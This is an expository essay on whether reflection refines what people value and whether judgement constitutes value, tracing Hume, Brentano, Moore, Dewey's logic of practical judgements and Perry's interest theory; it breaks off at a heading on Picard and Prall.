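# Can reflection refine what we value, and does judgement constitute value?

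## Two questions about valuing, and the answers Dewey inherited

The theory of value is the branch of philosophy that asks what it is for something to be good, beautiful or worth having, and how anyone could find out. People like and cherish things but also ask whether those things deserve it, and philosophers have long disagreed about what the asking accomplishes. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) worked on the problem for decades and came to hold that enjoyments become values only once thought has tested them. His critics replied that thinking may cause a feeling without being part of it or giving its object any value. Both sides drew on ideas that were already old, or at least in circulation, when Dewey began, and the most useful of these come from David Hume, Franz Brentano and G. E. Moore.

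Suppose a girl of sixteen loves a pop song. The last chorus, where the whole tune jumps up a step, moves her every time. At twenty she takes two years of harmony classes, learns that songwriters use that jump constantly, often when they have run out of ideas, and begins to anticipate it a minute ahead. Now the song irritates her, and she says it was never any good.

One question is whether her attitude to the song has become more reliable. She thinks it has, but people also go off songs because they have heard them too often or because their new friends sneer at them, and these changes can feel a lot like learning something. A separate question is whether, when she judged the song poor, she discovered something that was already true when she was sixteen, or whether her judgement, perhaps together with the judgements of people like her, helped to make it poor.

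### Some terms

Valuing a thing means holding it dear, in feeling and in readiness to act, with or without a judgement about it. The sixteen-year-old valued the song when she turned it up and played it again. Evaluation means asking and answering whether one ought to value a thing, and how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* attributes this distinction to Dewey, gives his other names for it (prizing and appraising, or esteeming and estimating), and notes that he used "valuation" for both valuing and evaluation. A child who jumps up and down at an ice cream cone and shouts "goody" is valuing it. If she remarks more coolly that she likes ice cream, she is reporting that she values it, but evaluation starts only when somebody asks whether the ice cream is worth going after.

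Some of the confusion comes from the history of the word "value". According to the encyclopedia entry *Value and Valuation*, it once meant the worth of a thing, mainly its economic worth. In the 1890s Alexius Meinong and Christian von Ehrenfels, two Austrian followers of Brentano, developed a general theory of value that covered ethics and aesthetics as well as economics. American philosophers, including Dewey, took up the idea with some excitement around the First World War. As a result, a phrase like "her values" can mean either the things she thinks good or things that are good. Anyone who switches between these meanings answers the question about the song's value without noticing.

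A thing has instrumental value when it is useful for getting something else of value, and intrinsic value when it is valuable in itself. *Value and Valuation* uses a violin to illustrate this difference and some finer ones that the American philosopher C. I. Lewis drew. A stick of wood is useful for making the violin, the violin is a means to good music, and the experience of hearing the music may be good because the hearer enjoys it for its own sake. Hardly anyone doubts that thinking helps us judge the wood, since whether it will make a good violin depends on what happens when a violin-maker uses it. It is less clear how thinking helps us judge the experience, which is not a means to anything further. The boundary between the two kinds of value is also less tidy than the violin suggests. Steinert (2023), in *Philosophy and Value*, reports Shelly Kagan's example of the pen with which Lincoln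 signed the Emancipation Proclamation, which Kagan thinks has intrinsic value because of what Lincoln did with it.

Two more terms describe how a thought can be related to a feeling. A relation is external if it leaves the things it relates as they were. A hat, for example, is the same hat on or off its peg. A relation is internal if it helps to make the things what they are, as a move is castling only in relation to the rules of chess. The listener's irritation could involve either kind. Her classes may have caused a feeling that she could equally have had for some other reason, as they might cause a headache, and in that case the thought is external to the feeling. Or she may be irritated at what she believes is a cheap trick, so that if she stopped believing this, any remaining feeling would be a different one. The thought is then internal. Either way, this is a fact about her feeling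 and leaves open what the song is worth, since even a thought that is internal to a feeling can be false.

### The refinement claim and the constitution claim

The refinement claim is that reflection and experience make evaluative attitudes more reliable. A thermometer is reliable when it matches the temperature, but there is nothing obvious for an attitude to a song to match. The listener's new attitude might match the truth about the song better. Some of that truth is plain fact, such as the key change, which she now hears for what it is and did not at sixteen. Philosophers dispute whether there is a further truth about how good the song is. Her new attitude might instead be more stable than the old one, which was always going to fade. It might bring her into agreement with people who know about music. Or it might serve her better later on, because the songs she picks now will go on satisfying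 her.

An attitude can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. Prejudices are among the most stable attitudes people have. Experts have agreed on fashions that the next generation of experts found embarrassing. A man who has talked himself into loving an expensive car he cannot return may be satisfied with it for years without learning anything about it. So evidence that reflection makes preferences steadier supports the refinement claim only for people who care about steadiness, or who have some further reason to think that steadiness and truth go together.

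The constitution claim is that an object's value consists, at least partly, in somebody's judging or approving of it in a certain way. The claim has many versions, since the approver might be one person or a whole public, ignorant or well informed, and the approval might be a feeling or a considered verdict.

One can accept either claim and reject the other. Assaying gold illustrates refinement without constitution. An assayer gets better with practice at telling gold from pyrites, but the assayer's judgement doesn't make anything gold. Someone who thinks of beauty this way will say that the harmony classes made the listener better at detecting beauty that had been present or absent from the start. Money illustrates constitution without refinement. A banknote is legal tender because the right authority declares it so, and it would be odd to ask whether the authority has become more reliable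 at declaring. A philosopher who thinks that a song is good for a person just because that person approves of it at the time ought to say something similar about the listener. The song was good for her at sixteen and is bad for her now, and she was right both times. Her studies changed whether the song was good for her without making her a better judge of it. One can also reject both claims, as a romantic might who believed that beauty is really there and that schooling makes people less able to perceive it.

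The standard way to find out whether someone thinks judgement constitutes value is to adapt a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Similarly, we can ask whether people judge a thing valuable because it is valuable, or whether it is valuable because they judge it so. Toxicologists call arsenic a poison because it is one, whereas a banknote is money because people treat it as money. Perfect agreement between judgements and value would not settle the question, which is about which explains the other. If every trained listener disliked a song, and the song was bad, one could still ask whether it was bad because they disliked it or they disliked it because it was bad.

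Subjectivists hold that attitudes confer value, while objectivists hold that a thing has its value whatever anyone feels. Steinert points out that both think a thing's ordinary features, here the tune and the chords, make it valuable, so the test is not about whether those features matter. Subjectivists add that the features would make nothing valuable without somebody's attitude towards them.

### Hume's true critics

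Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) gives the fullest early account of how attitudes improve. He wrote it in a hurry because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he needed to fill out a planned volume after withdrawing essays on suicide and the immortality of the soul.

Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste" starts from two pieces of common sense that conflict. The first is that there is no disputing about taste. A belief can be wrong because it refers to something beyond itself, but a sentiment, Hume's word for a feeling such as approval or dislike, does not, so a thousand people can have different sentiments about one poem without any of them being in error. The second is that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would be as ridiculous as someone who called a molehill as high as Tenerife.

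Hume keeps the idea that beauty belongs to the sentiment and is not a quality in the object, but he denies that this makes all tastes equal. Certain qualities in objects are naturally suited to produce the sentiment in human beings, and when they fail to, the fault may lie with the perceiver. A man with a fever, for example, is a poor judge of flavours. Hume uses a story from *Don Quixote* to show what a better perceiver would be like. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one objects to a hint of leather and the other to a hint of iron. The company laughs at them both until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

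That sensitivity to small ingredients is delicacy, one of five marks of the true critic. The other four are practice in a particular art, comparison between works of different kinds and degrees of merit, freedom from prejudice, and good sense. A critic without delicacy notices only the obvious. One without practice has a confused first impression, and Hume recommends going through any important work more than once, partly because some florid beauty pleases at first but soon palls. The listener's song may well have had this sort of beauty. A critic who has never compared works will admire a crude painting, since even the crudest has some lustre. Prejudice keeps a critic from taking the point of view the work requires, as when he reads an enemy's book as an enemy. A critic who lacks good sense cannot keep the parts of a long work in mind together, or tell whether they serve its purpose. Hume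 says that where people with all five marks agree, their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, observes that, of the five, only delicacy belongs to taste itself. Practice and comparison are procedures for improving taste, while good sense and freedom from prejudice are intellectual virtues that taste often needs. On this reading, Hume's essay is an unusually detailed version of the refinement claim, because he names both the activities that improve an attitude and the faults they remove.

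A fair amount of the improvement comes from thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Hume's second *Enquiry*, where he allows that the fine arts often call for much reasoning before a person can feel the proper sentiment, and that argument and reflection can correct a "false relish". But the reasoning only prepares the person to feel the sentiment, and the verdict depends on that feeling. Someone who worked out that a sonnet had every merit in the textbook, but felt nothing, would not yet have found it beautiful. Hume did not talk about internal and external relations, but his view seems closer to the external one.

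Hume is harder to place on the Euthyphro test. Because he takes sentiment to be the source of beauty, he accepts some form of the constitution claim, with feeling in place of judgement. It is less clear whose feeling counts, and whether the critics' joint verdict makes a work beautiful or only reveals that it is. Some commentators take him to mean that beauty is a disposition to please under good conditions, much as buoyancy is a disposition to float. On that reading, the critics only register beauty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts this reading, in part because Hume denied that verdicts of taste are true or false, whereas a claim that something would please under certain conditions must be one or the other.

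Hume also set a limit to refinement. A reader may love Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can rank these preferences, because they come from age and temperament, not from any defect. Hume would want to know whether the listener's taste changed because her classes removed a fault in her hearing or because she got older.

Readers have long complained that the account is circular. Windsor quotes Peter Kivy's 1967 version: good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are those who approve good works. Hume saw a difficulty here and answered that whether someone has good sense or is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about like any other. That seems right for those two qualities, since we can tell that someone is muddled or biased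 without looking at any art. The problem is delicacy, which in the arts means responding to just those qualities that naturally please or displease, because the critics were supposed to tell everyone else which qualities those are.

The best reply, which Windsor develops on Hume's behalf, relies on the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later, in Hume's day, he still pleased them in Paris and London. People can notice this without first identifying a true critic. From works that last, they can draw rough rules about what pleases and what spoils, and use those rules to check someone's delicacy in a disputed case. Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery arguing over Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that a disciple's receding hand is too large. The other had not noticed, but has to admit that it is a fault by a rule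 he already accepts. The rule supports the first visitor's judgement, as the key supported the wine tasters'. A single case proves little, but several give some evidence about who has the finer taste.

This breaks the circle but relies heavily on durability, and durable admiration is still only admiration. Windsor acknowledges the theory's weaknesses. Caravaggio himself was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth, and art historians usually credit his return to a critic, Roberto Longhi. It is also unclear why having these five qualities should make someone's approval count for more than other people's. Hume appeals to a universal sentiment in their favour. Windsor doubts that it is universal, since some dance music may appeal most to listeners whose good sense is impaired, and proposes letting different arts have their own communities of taste, each with its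 own marks of a good critic. That is probably the most defensible form of the theory, but it gives up much of what Hume wanted, since he thought the principles of taste were nearly the same in everyone.

### Brentano's correct love

Hume's problem was hard because he thought feelings refer to nothing beyond themselves. Franz Brentano disagreed, and argued in an 1889 lecture to the Vienna Law Society (published in English in 1902) that feelings can be correct or incorrect, much as judgements can.

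Brentano argued by analogy with judgement. He divided mental acts into presentations, in which something merely comes before the mind, judgements, and feelings. In a judgement we accept or reject an object, and we can do so correctly or incorrectly. He held that the same is true of feelings, where the two options are love and hate, in a sense broad enough to cover any attitude for or against something. He then defined value in terms of correctness. A thing is good if it is correct to love it, bad if it is correct to hate it, and indifferent if neither is correct. It is better than another thing if it is correct to prefer it. So a person who loved error for its own sake would be making a mistake in feeling, even if he never drew a false conclusion from it. Hume also allowed that a sentiment could be erroneous, but he meant that it came from a faulty organ, whereas Brentano meant that it was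 wrong about its object.

Brentano explains value in terms of love, but his account does not fit easily under the constitution claim, because nobody's actual love confers value. Something may be worthy of love even if no one has ever come across it, or unworthy even if everyone adores it. Since he defines the good as what it is correct to love, he cannot explain correct love as love of a good object. He thought instead that people experience correct love at first hand and form the concept of the good from that experience. This is little help when two people disagree and each experiences their own love as correct. Still, as Steinert notes, Brentano's was one of the earliest accounts of value as what merits a favourable attitude. Philosophers who now describe emotions as fitting or unfitting are working in the same tradition.

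### Moore and the open question

G. E. Moore knew of no better discussion of the basic principles of ethics than Brentano's, but he rejected its central definition. Reviewing *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, the English edition of Brentano's lecture, Moore (1903) credits him with seeing that the truth of "this is good in itself" does not depend on anybody's feelings or desires. In *La valeur intrinsèque chez Brentano et Moore*, Baldwin (1999) treats their disagreement over what such a truth is about as metaphysical, with Moore a realist about intrinsic value as such and Brentano understanding it through the love that a thing merits.

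Moore's best-known argument, the open question argument, is in his *Principia Ethica*, also of 1903. It applies to any definition of "good", such as "what people approve of after reflection". If that definition were right, asking whether something people approve of after reflection is good would amount to asking whether they approve after reflection of what they approve of after reflection, and nobody could seriously wonder about that. But people do seriously wonder whether the things they approve of after reflection are good. The listener can ask the same kind of question about badness. She may grant that she and all her classmates have thought hard about the song and dislike it, and still wonder whether it is really bad or whether they have all picked up the same snobbery. So the definition fails. Moore thought every other definition would fail in the same way, and concluded that "good"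 stands for a simple property that no one can analyse into anything else. He also gives the Euthyphro test a firm answer. *Value and Valuation* lists him with Plato and Henry Sidgwick among those who hold that things have value whether or not anyone desires or enjoys them, and whatever God's attitude to them may be.

In the review Moore argues similarly about truth. Brentano had defined the true as what it is correct to believe, and Moore replies that one can sensibly ask whether it is right to believe everything that is true, so these must be two ideas. Against the definition of "good" he relies more on a counterexample. He says that beautiful objects without life or mind are worthy of love, yet may have no goodness in themselves, and that our duty is to bring about what is good rather than whatever is most lovable. He also thinks Brentano identified the right concept but applied it to the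 wrong thing, because for Moore, to call the love of something correct is simply to say that the loving is good. Many readers do not share Moore's view of beautiful objects, and the counterexample will not persuade them.

Moore also argues in the review that great pleasure in something bad is worse than slight pleasure in it. If so, enjoyment does not add a fixed amount of good, and the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. We could not then tell how good an experience was from how much someone enjoyed it.

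The open question argument is weaker than its fame suggests, because two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Whether water was H₂O was an open question until chemists settled it by investigation, and the earlier doubts did not show that water was something else. Moore may therefore have shown that "good" does not mean "approved after reflection", but being good could still consist in being approved after reflection. The constitution claim is about value and not about a word, so it needs only that possibility. Even on meaning the argument is not decisive, since a correct definition can be unobvious. A child who knows what a circle is may have to think before agreeing that all its points are the same distance from the centre.

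Moore's view leaves plenty of room for refinement. If goodness is there regardless of anyone's attitude, then attitudes can match it well or badly, and clear thinking might improve the match. But Moore doesn't explain how. Philosophers of his school hold that people know the basic truths about value by intuition and can give no argument for them, so two careful people who disagree have nothing further to examine. Hume also had an argument that counts against any view of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. If people could recognise virtue or beauty without feeling anything, the recognition would give them no motive to act on it. The listener might know for certain that her song was bad and go on playing it every evening with the same pleasure.

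## Dewey's practical judgements, 1903 to 1916

Moore's school held that people know by intuition what is good, which left little role for thinking. John Dewey and his collaborators began instead with what happens when someone has to decide. In *Valuation as a Logical Process*, an essay in a volume on logic that Dewey edited in 1903, Henry Waldgrave Stuart argued that we reach judgements of value by the same kind of process as judgements of physical fact, and that both are objective in the same sense. Stuart used "valuation" to mean only evaluation.

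Stuart's main example is a man who wants to build a house on a certain plot. The man can learn everything about the timber and the ground and still be unable to start, because the house will block his neighbours' view, and because the money could go towards old debts that he owes but no court would enforce. Stuart calls a problem ethical when two ends clash directly, as they do here. He calls it economic when the ends don't conflict in themselves but draw on the same limited supply, as when someone must choose between more books and the winter's fuel.

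Stuart argues that such judgements are objective by asking when we become aware of anything as an object. A man running from a wild animal picks up a stone. If it suits him perfectly, he throws it without a thought. If it looks as though it might crumble, he hesitates, and only then does he notice it as a thing with properties. Stuart thinks that a half-accepted plan resists us in the same way, so the plan is an object too, and in judging its value we find out something about it. He describes this process as "constructive of an order of reality". Judging also changes the standards people bring to it. While temptation and conscience merely pull against each other, the stronger wins and the person has made no judgement. Judgement starts when he asks what the temptation really offers and what the old rule was protecting, and he may revise both as a result.

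Stuart considers two objections. One is that anybody can look at a stone, whereas the value of a plan depends on one person's temperament and history. He replies that what we notice about a stone also depends on our purposes, so people who share knowledge of a fact must already share an interest. The other objection is that people's valuations change without their feeling that they have corrected a mistake. Stuart answers that each valuation is true for its own situation, and is mistaken only if the result it led us to expect doesn't follow even though conditions seem the same. This is hard to apply to the listener who stopped liking her pop song, because Stuart has no rule for deciding whether her two years of harmony classes count as a change in conditions. If they do, she was right at sixteen and is right at twenty, and her taste has not become more reliable. If they don't, she was wrong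 at sixteen.

In *The Problem of Values*, Dewey (1913) posed eight questions about value, after a committee of the American Philosophical Association asked members how to frame the problem for discussion at the association's next meeting. He asked whether values come before reflective judgement or depend on it. If they come first, judgement might reveal them unchanged, alter them, or produce new ones, and he asked whether altering and producing values was essential to judgement or a side effect. He also asked whether tying values to the behaviour of living things makes them subjective, and hinted that it need not. He answered most of these questions two years later, in "The Logic of Judgments of Practice".

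### The logic Dewey was attacking

That essay appeared in a journal in 1915, and Dewey (1916) reprinted it the following year as the last chapter of *Essays in Experimental Logic*. He aimed it at the neorealists, a group of British and American philosophers who held that a true proposition corresponds to something that is the case whether or not anyone judges it to be. Welchman (2002), in *Logic and Judgments of Practice*, describes their views on ethics. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1910 that the aim of ethics is to find true propositions about virtuous and vicious conduct, and that these are as much a part of truth as propositions about oxygen. At that time he agreed with Moore that ethical propositions describe a property outside the natural world. The American Ralph Barton Perry thought that value comes from liking. Suppose someone likes the *Mona Lisa*, believing that Leonardo painted it.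 Perry distinguishes two ordinary judgements, that she likes the picture and that Leonardo painted it, from the liking itself, which he says is no more a judgement than walking into the Louvre is.

The neorealists disagreed about what value is, but they all took a judgement of value to be a report, either of a special property or of somebody's liking. On this view, the value exists before the judgement, and the judgement doesn't change it. Dewey objected that a whole class of judgements are not reports. Logicians had forms for saying that a thing has a property or stands in some relation to another thing, but Russell's inventory had no form for "He had better consult a physician" or "this is a good time to build a house". Dewey called these practical judgements, and his thesis is that a judgement of value is one of them.

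Reviewing the book in 1919, Russell said he did not accept Dewey's suggestion that practical judgements have a special form. Welchman thinks that Dewey had found a real gap, part of which later logicians filled with symbols for "ought" and "possibly". But a realist can use those symbols and still believe that "he ought to see a doctor" is true or false before anybody considers it. To challenge that belief, Dewey has to show that judging affects the thing judged.

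### How a practical judgement works

To show this, Dewey needs his distinction between prizing and appraising, two things he thinks philosophers have confused since the Middle Ages. He agrees with Hume about prizing, and quotes his remark that an angry man's passion no more refers to anything else than his being over five feet tall does. Dewey compares prizing with eating. A man who eats whatever is in front of him treats it as food, but he hasn't judged that it is food, and a doctor may later tell him that it was poison. He makes that judgement only when he considers what it will do to his body. In the same way, he judges an enjoyable thing to be good only when he considers what it will lead to beyond the enjoyment.

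Welchman uses the distinction to answer Moore. "Pleasure is good" may record that the speaker finds her pleasure good, and she can still ask how it compares with the alternatives. If so, Moore's question stays open because "good" has two uses, and we don't need an unanalysable property to explain why.

A man who feels ill and concludes that he had better see a doctor is appraising an unfinished situation. His symptoms are definite, but his judgement also concerns what happens next. Dewey insists that the situation itself is incomplete, not just the man's state of mind. Similarly, when someone decides against giving money to a street beggar, the judgement is as much about the beggar, the state of society and the local charities as about the person deciding.

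Many other propositions also concern unfinished matters, such as "It will probably rain", but saying this does not help bring on the rain. When the sick man concludes that he had better see a doctor, his conclusion helps get him there. The judgement is thus one of the means by which the situation is completed, whether well or badly. A geologist's mistake about the age of a rock does not change the rock, but a patient who wrongly decides to stay at home may make himself worse.

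According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the content of the judgement is conditional: if one did a certain thing, certain consequences would follow, and one would value them. For example, if the man sees a doctor, he will get treatment, be back at work in a week and be glad of it. The judgement covers the means and the end together, an idea Dewey developed much further in later books. Dewey adds that the man is also guessing which facts matter. He compares the man to an astronomer predicting the return of a comet, who may observe and calculate faultlessly but leave out something that affects the comet's path.

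Acting on the judgement tests it. The man goes to the doctor, and things turn out as he expected or they don't. Dewey says this outcome *is* the truth or falsity of the judgement, so in practical matters being true and being verified are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the whole account as "try it, you'll like it".

This gives the refinement claim a mechanism that Moore never supplied, because people can act on their value judgements, notice what happens and do better next time. But the test is less decisive than it sounds, because most practical judgements compare one course of action with another, and the man finds out only about the one he took. He might have recovered just as quickly in bed. Doctors can compare treatments by running trials on many patients, but nobody can do the same when deciding whom to marry. Later critics added that no action can now test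 a verdict on what somebody did long ago.

Dewey himself pressed a worse difficulty against hedonists, who measure value in units of pleasure and pain. What a person will feel depends partly on his character, and his actions change his character. Someone who keeps doing a thing that gives him pangs of sympathy will eventually stop having them, and will then feel more pleasure than pain. This is a good objection to hedonism, but it seems just as good against "try it, you'll like it", since the callous man has tried it and does like it. Dewey's own standard is a rule for carrying out an inquiry, under which people must examine everything at work in the situation and suppress nothing. That presumably includes what they are doing to themselves. The rule will help a man who still worries about growing callous, but it is harder to see how it helps once he has stopped worrying, since Dewey allows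 no ready-made standard outside the inquiry that the man could fail to meet.

### Buying a suit

Dewey's most detailed example is a man who needs something to wear and has several suits to choose from. Each has a price, a pattern and a certain durability. The man may have to work to discover these, but his judgement doesn't affect them. Dewey calls them data for a valuation and denies that they are values yet. The man has to judge how much each of these properties should count.

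In an invented example, two suits each get marks out of ten for cheapness, durability and style. A suit's score is the sum of its marks, each multiplied by the weight given to that quality.

| Suit | Cheapness | Durability | Style | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 9 | 3 | 5 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Blue | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.2 | 6.4 |

If the buyer never reconsiders his first set of weights, he chooses the grey suit, and someone else could have made the choice from his list. Dewey says that a man who had already decided that cheapness constituted value would just take the cheapest suit and have nothing to judge.

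Suppose the buyer then inspects the grey suit and finds that the cloth is shoddy, which is wool recovered from old rags. Its 3 for durability already allows for this, so none of the marks changes. But he had seen the low price as thrifty, and now he thinks it would mean having to buy another suit next year. He cuts the weight of cheapness to 0.3, raises the weight of durability to 0.5, and buys the blue suit. Dewey uses shoddy to make the same point, arguing that finding it doesn't change the cloth's durability but does change the weight of cheapness, which would be impossible if cheapness already had a definite value. He concludes that the standard takes shape during the choice.

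A sceptic could reply that the buyer had a fixed standard all along and had put it badly. Suppose the grey suit costs $20 and lasts one winter, while the blue one costs $40 and lasts four. Suppose also that he really cares about the cost per winter, which is $20 for the grey suit and $10 for the blue. The price on the label was a poor guide to this, and the shoddy cloth made him realise it. On this account, he discovered what followed from something he already valued.

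Dewey would ask where that earlier standard came from. If every choice needs an earlier standard, then that standard needs one too, and so on back to a supreme good. He thinks people could know such a good only by intuition or by adding up units of past pleasure and pain, and he rejects both. No pleasure has a fixed worth from one case to the next. The pleasure of eating lobster, for example, is worth more or less depending on how one judges the indigestion afterwards.

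This is a fair argument against a supreme standard, but the sceptic needs only a modest standard. A man can care about his clothing bill without thinking it the highest good, and his caring may be enough to guide the weights, though it probably won't fix them exactly. In the table, with style held at 0.2, the grey suit wins if cheapness has a weight above 0.42, and the blue suit wins if the weight is lower. Suppose the buyer can conclude from everything he cares about only that the weight should be between 0.35 and 0.5. Then what he already cares about doesn't settle which suit is better for him, and he has to settle it in the shop. Dewey's account is most convincing for choices like this.

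### What deliberation leaves alone

Dewey anticipates the objection that the buyer must at least value having clothes, or he wouldn't be in the shop. He answers that the man buys a suit because he has to. The man's need starts the deliberation and getting a suit ends it, but he never appraises the need. Dewey notes that ordinary speech calls such things "invaluable", which he takes to mean outside the range of valuation altogether. He admits that judgement at some point comes up against "the brute act of holding something dear".

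What counts as invaluable can change from one situation to the next. Welchman describes a party guest who nibbles canapés with pleasure while she talks, until someone mentions that they contain foie gras. Now she has to weigh her enjoyment against her objection to cruelty. She takes the objection for granted as she does, though on another day she might examine it too.

People also come to a new situation with the results of earlier deliberations, their own and their community's, in a rough order of preference. Dewey thinks ignoring these would be foolish, but he treats them only as presumptions. How far to trust one depends on how closely the new situation resembles the old, and on how carefully people noted the consequences last time. This gives "more reliable" a definite sense, since we can judge a valuing by its record, as we judge a weather forecaster.

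In the same year as the reprint, Dewey stated the limit more strongly in *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916). "Intrinsic values are not objects of judgment," he writes. He says that goods have no order of value apart from situations that call for a choice. He imagines a man who at different times enjoys talking with friends, hearing a symphony, eating a meal, reading a book and earning money. Each is good in its own place, and the man compares them only when two of them compete. If he has just eaten and seldom gets to hear music, he will choose the concert, and if he is starving he will choose the meal. Once he compares them, he is treating them as means to something further, which he leaves unjudged.

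This seems to conflict with the essay, where Dewey says that value exists only where people have desires and must deliberate to choose. In *Educational Values*, the symphony has value while the man is simply enjoying it, and Dewey even says that if pupils are genuinely absorbed in Latin, this alone proves that Latin has value. The conflict is largely verbal, because in the essay he reserves "value" for what judgement settles, and in the chapter he applies it to prized things too. But it matters for the claim that judgement constitutes value, since in the chapter's sense many things have value that nobody has ever judged. It also matters for whether reflection can refine what we value. If judgements are never about intrinsic value, nobody can judge it rightly or wrongly, and reflection can improve only our view of what things lead to. On this account, the listener could not have been mistaken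 in loving her song for itself at sixteen.

### A new valuing or a new value

Dewey knew his main conclusion would shock people. He says that to judge value is to engage in "instituting a determinate value where none is given". He could mean that judging produces a new valuing, so that the person comes to hold something dear, or becomes ready to pursue it, in a way he wasn't before. Or he could mean that judging produces a value, so that the thing is worth having at least partly because the person judged that it was. Only the second reading is a version of the claim that judgement constitutes value.

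Dewey has a good case that reflection can produce a new valuing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him this way, and gives the example of a lactose-intolerant woman who discovers that ice cream is causing her stomach aches. She considers taking pills or giving up ice cream, and settles on a lactose-free kind that tastes just as good. She now wants something different from what she wanted before, and she knows why. Dewey also holds that reflection makes a difference even to someone who carries on exactly as before, because an act has a different meaning for a person who has chosen it after thinking.

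Dewey goes further in his introduction to the 1916 collection, where he says that objects gain depth of meaning from earlier thought and keep it after the thinking has stopped. The trained listener now hears the key change as a cliché without having to work out that it is one. This suggests that thought can be part of a feeling. Yet in the essay he also says that a full experience of music may depend on earlier analysis without the hearing itself becoming an act of knowledge. The two remarks are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether the earlier thinking is part of what the listener feels or only its cause. Dewey spent much of the next decade arguing about this with philosophers who identified value with liking.

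Dewey returns to the sick man to support the stronger conclusion. The doctor already exists, but the man judges that seeing the doctor would be good, and that will happen only if he judges that it should. Similarly, he had his health in the past, but he judges that getting it back would be good, and that is also still to come. Dewey argues that the value therefore cannot be something already there for the judgement to report.

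The premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The man's judgement helps to bring about the visit, but whether it also makes the visit good is a further question. A baker's decision to bake helps to produce a loaf, but it isn't why bread is nourishing. If the man decided against going, we would normally say that seeing the doctor would have been better and that he failed to realise this. He could not be mistaken in this way if his decision made staying at home the good course for him. Dewey also wants to allow for such mistakes, since he holds that the outcome can prove a judgement false. But in this case the judgement is proved false because the man got worse and minded, and his judgement did not make getting worse bad.

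Dewey gets closer to his conclusion by defining a judged value as the influence that judgement gives to some quality in deciding what to do. In that sense, the buyer does create the value of durability when he raises its weight from 0.2 to 0.5. But then the claim is true only because of how Dewey uses the word. The elbows of the grey suit will wear through by February whatever weight the buyer gives durability, and the Euthyphro question comes up again. Does he give durability more weight because it matters in a suit that he will wear all winter, or does it matter because he has given it more weight?

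Dewey also argues that his opponents have three options. They can say that practical judgements are an illusion, that the future must repeat the past or copy something eternal, or that the object of a practical judgement is a change whose nature depends on the judgement. Most people will choose the third, but a realist about value can choose it too. Moore, for example, thought we have a duty to bring about what is good, and bringing something about is a change.

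So the 1915 argument establishes that judgement produces new valuings, but not that it produces value in general. Something like that may be true when the facts and the person's existing cares do not settle the choice. If the buyer could reasonably have given cheapness a weight of either 0.35 or 0.5, he may make the blue suit the better one for him by resolving to be someone who pays for good cloth. Even then, he is working with things he already prized, such as being warm, presentable and out of debt.

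## The dispute over liking and thought, 1914 to 1925

If we only judge things that people already prize, perhaps prizing alone makes them valuable, and in judging them we only recognise that value. Three American philosophers, Ralph Barton Perry, Maurice Picard and D. W. Prall, defended versions of this view between 1914 and 1923, and Dewey argued against it until 1925. All four agreed that thinking affects what people like, but they disagreed about whether the thinking becomes part of the liking and whether liking something without any thought can give it value.

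### Perry on interest

Perry gave the opening paper, *The Definition of Value* (1914), when the American Philosophical Association met to discuss value. In it he complains that nobody can collect values as one collects butterflies, because it is unclear where a value stops. The *Mona Lisa* is good and its theft was evil, but what makes the picture good may include things outside the frame, such as people's enjoyment of it, its fame or its history.

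Perry examines the existing definitions of value and finds that they work only if they rely on somebody's liking. Some philosophers had said, for example, that a good thing is a good specimen of its kind. Perry replies that the worst specimen of a man may be a perfect specimen of a drunkard, and that this perfection has value only to someone who wants to study a clear case of drunkenness. He therefore says that a thing has value in so far as it fulfils an interest, by which he means a liking or a disliking, including one that is only a standing tendency. To like something present is to try to prolong it. Moore had objected that if each speaker meant only his own interest by "good", two people arguing about whether something was good would be talking about different things. Perry can answer this objection because, on his definition, anybody's interest counts.

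Judgement, on this view, only records the value that liking creates. "To like or dislike an object is to create that object's value," Perry writes, and to be aware of the liking is to know the value. He thinks the only alternative is that liking detects value, in which case value must be a quality the object has anyway, which takes us back to Moore's unanalysable goodness. To choose between the two, Perry tries to work out where such qualities are. The more closely he attends to the blue of the sky, the more firmly it belongs to the sky, but when he attends to the dullness of a dull meeting, he finds only a bored person. This test works well for dullness but less well for the grace of a melody, since a listener who attends closely to the grace is likely to find it in the tune.

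Perry gives thought a second role, because people often like a thing on some supposition about it. A man may admire a painting because he thinks Titian painted it, a statue because he thinks it is marble, or lace because he thinks it is handmade. He stops liking the statue if he learns that it is plaster, and the lace if he learns that a machine made it. Perry calls a liking of this kind a valuation and says that we can test it by testing the supposition. He calls a valuation "true", in a special sense, if it survives more information.

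That is a version of the refinement claim, but Perry insists that well-founded likings are superior only in amount. They last longer, and they often bring more than one satisfaction, as when someone wants a medicine to cure a cold and gets both the medicine and the cure. A liking that rests on a mistake still gives its object some value, but less. Perry treats every other supposedly higher interest the same way. The considered will of a whole person outranks a passing impulse only because it fulfils more interests. He doesn't explain how to add interests up, which makes this harder to assess, and he lists the measurement of value among the problems he will not discuss.

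The appeal to amount also has trouble with undiscovered mistakes. Suppose a man enjoys a plaster statue for thirty years, believing it is marble, and dies without learning the truth. His liking lasted as long as a liking for real marble would have. Perry can say that the man wanted to own marble and never did, so one of his interests went unfulfilled. But Perry also says that a person may simply like to think that his possessions are safe, and that this liking can continue undisturbed after the possessions are gone. If the man simply liked to think that he owned marble, his interest was fulfilled.

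### Picard and Prall

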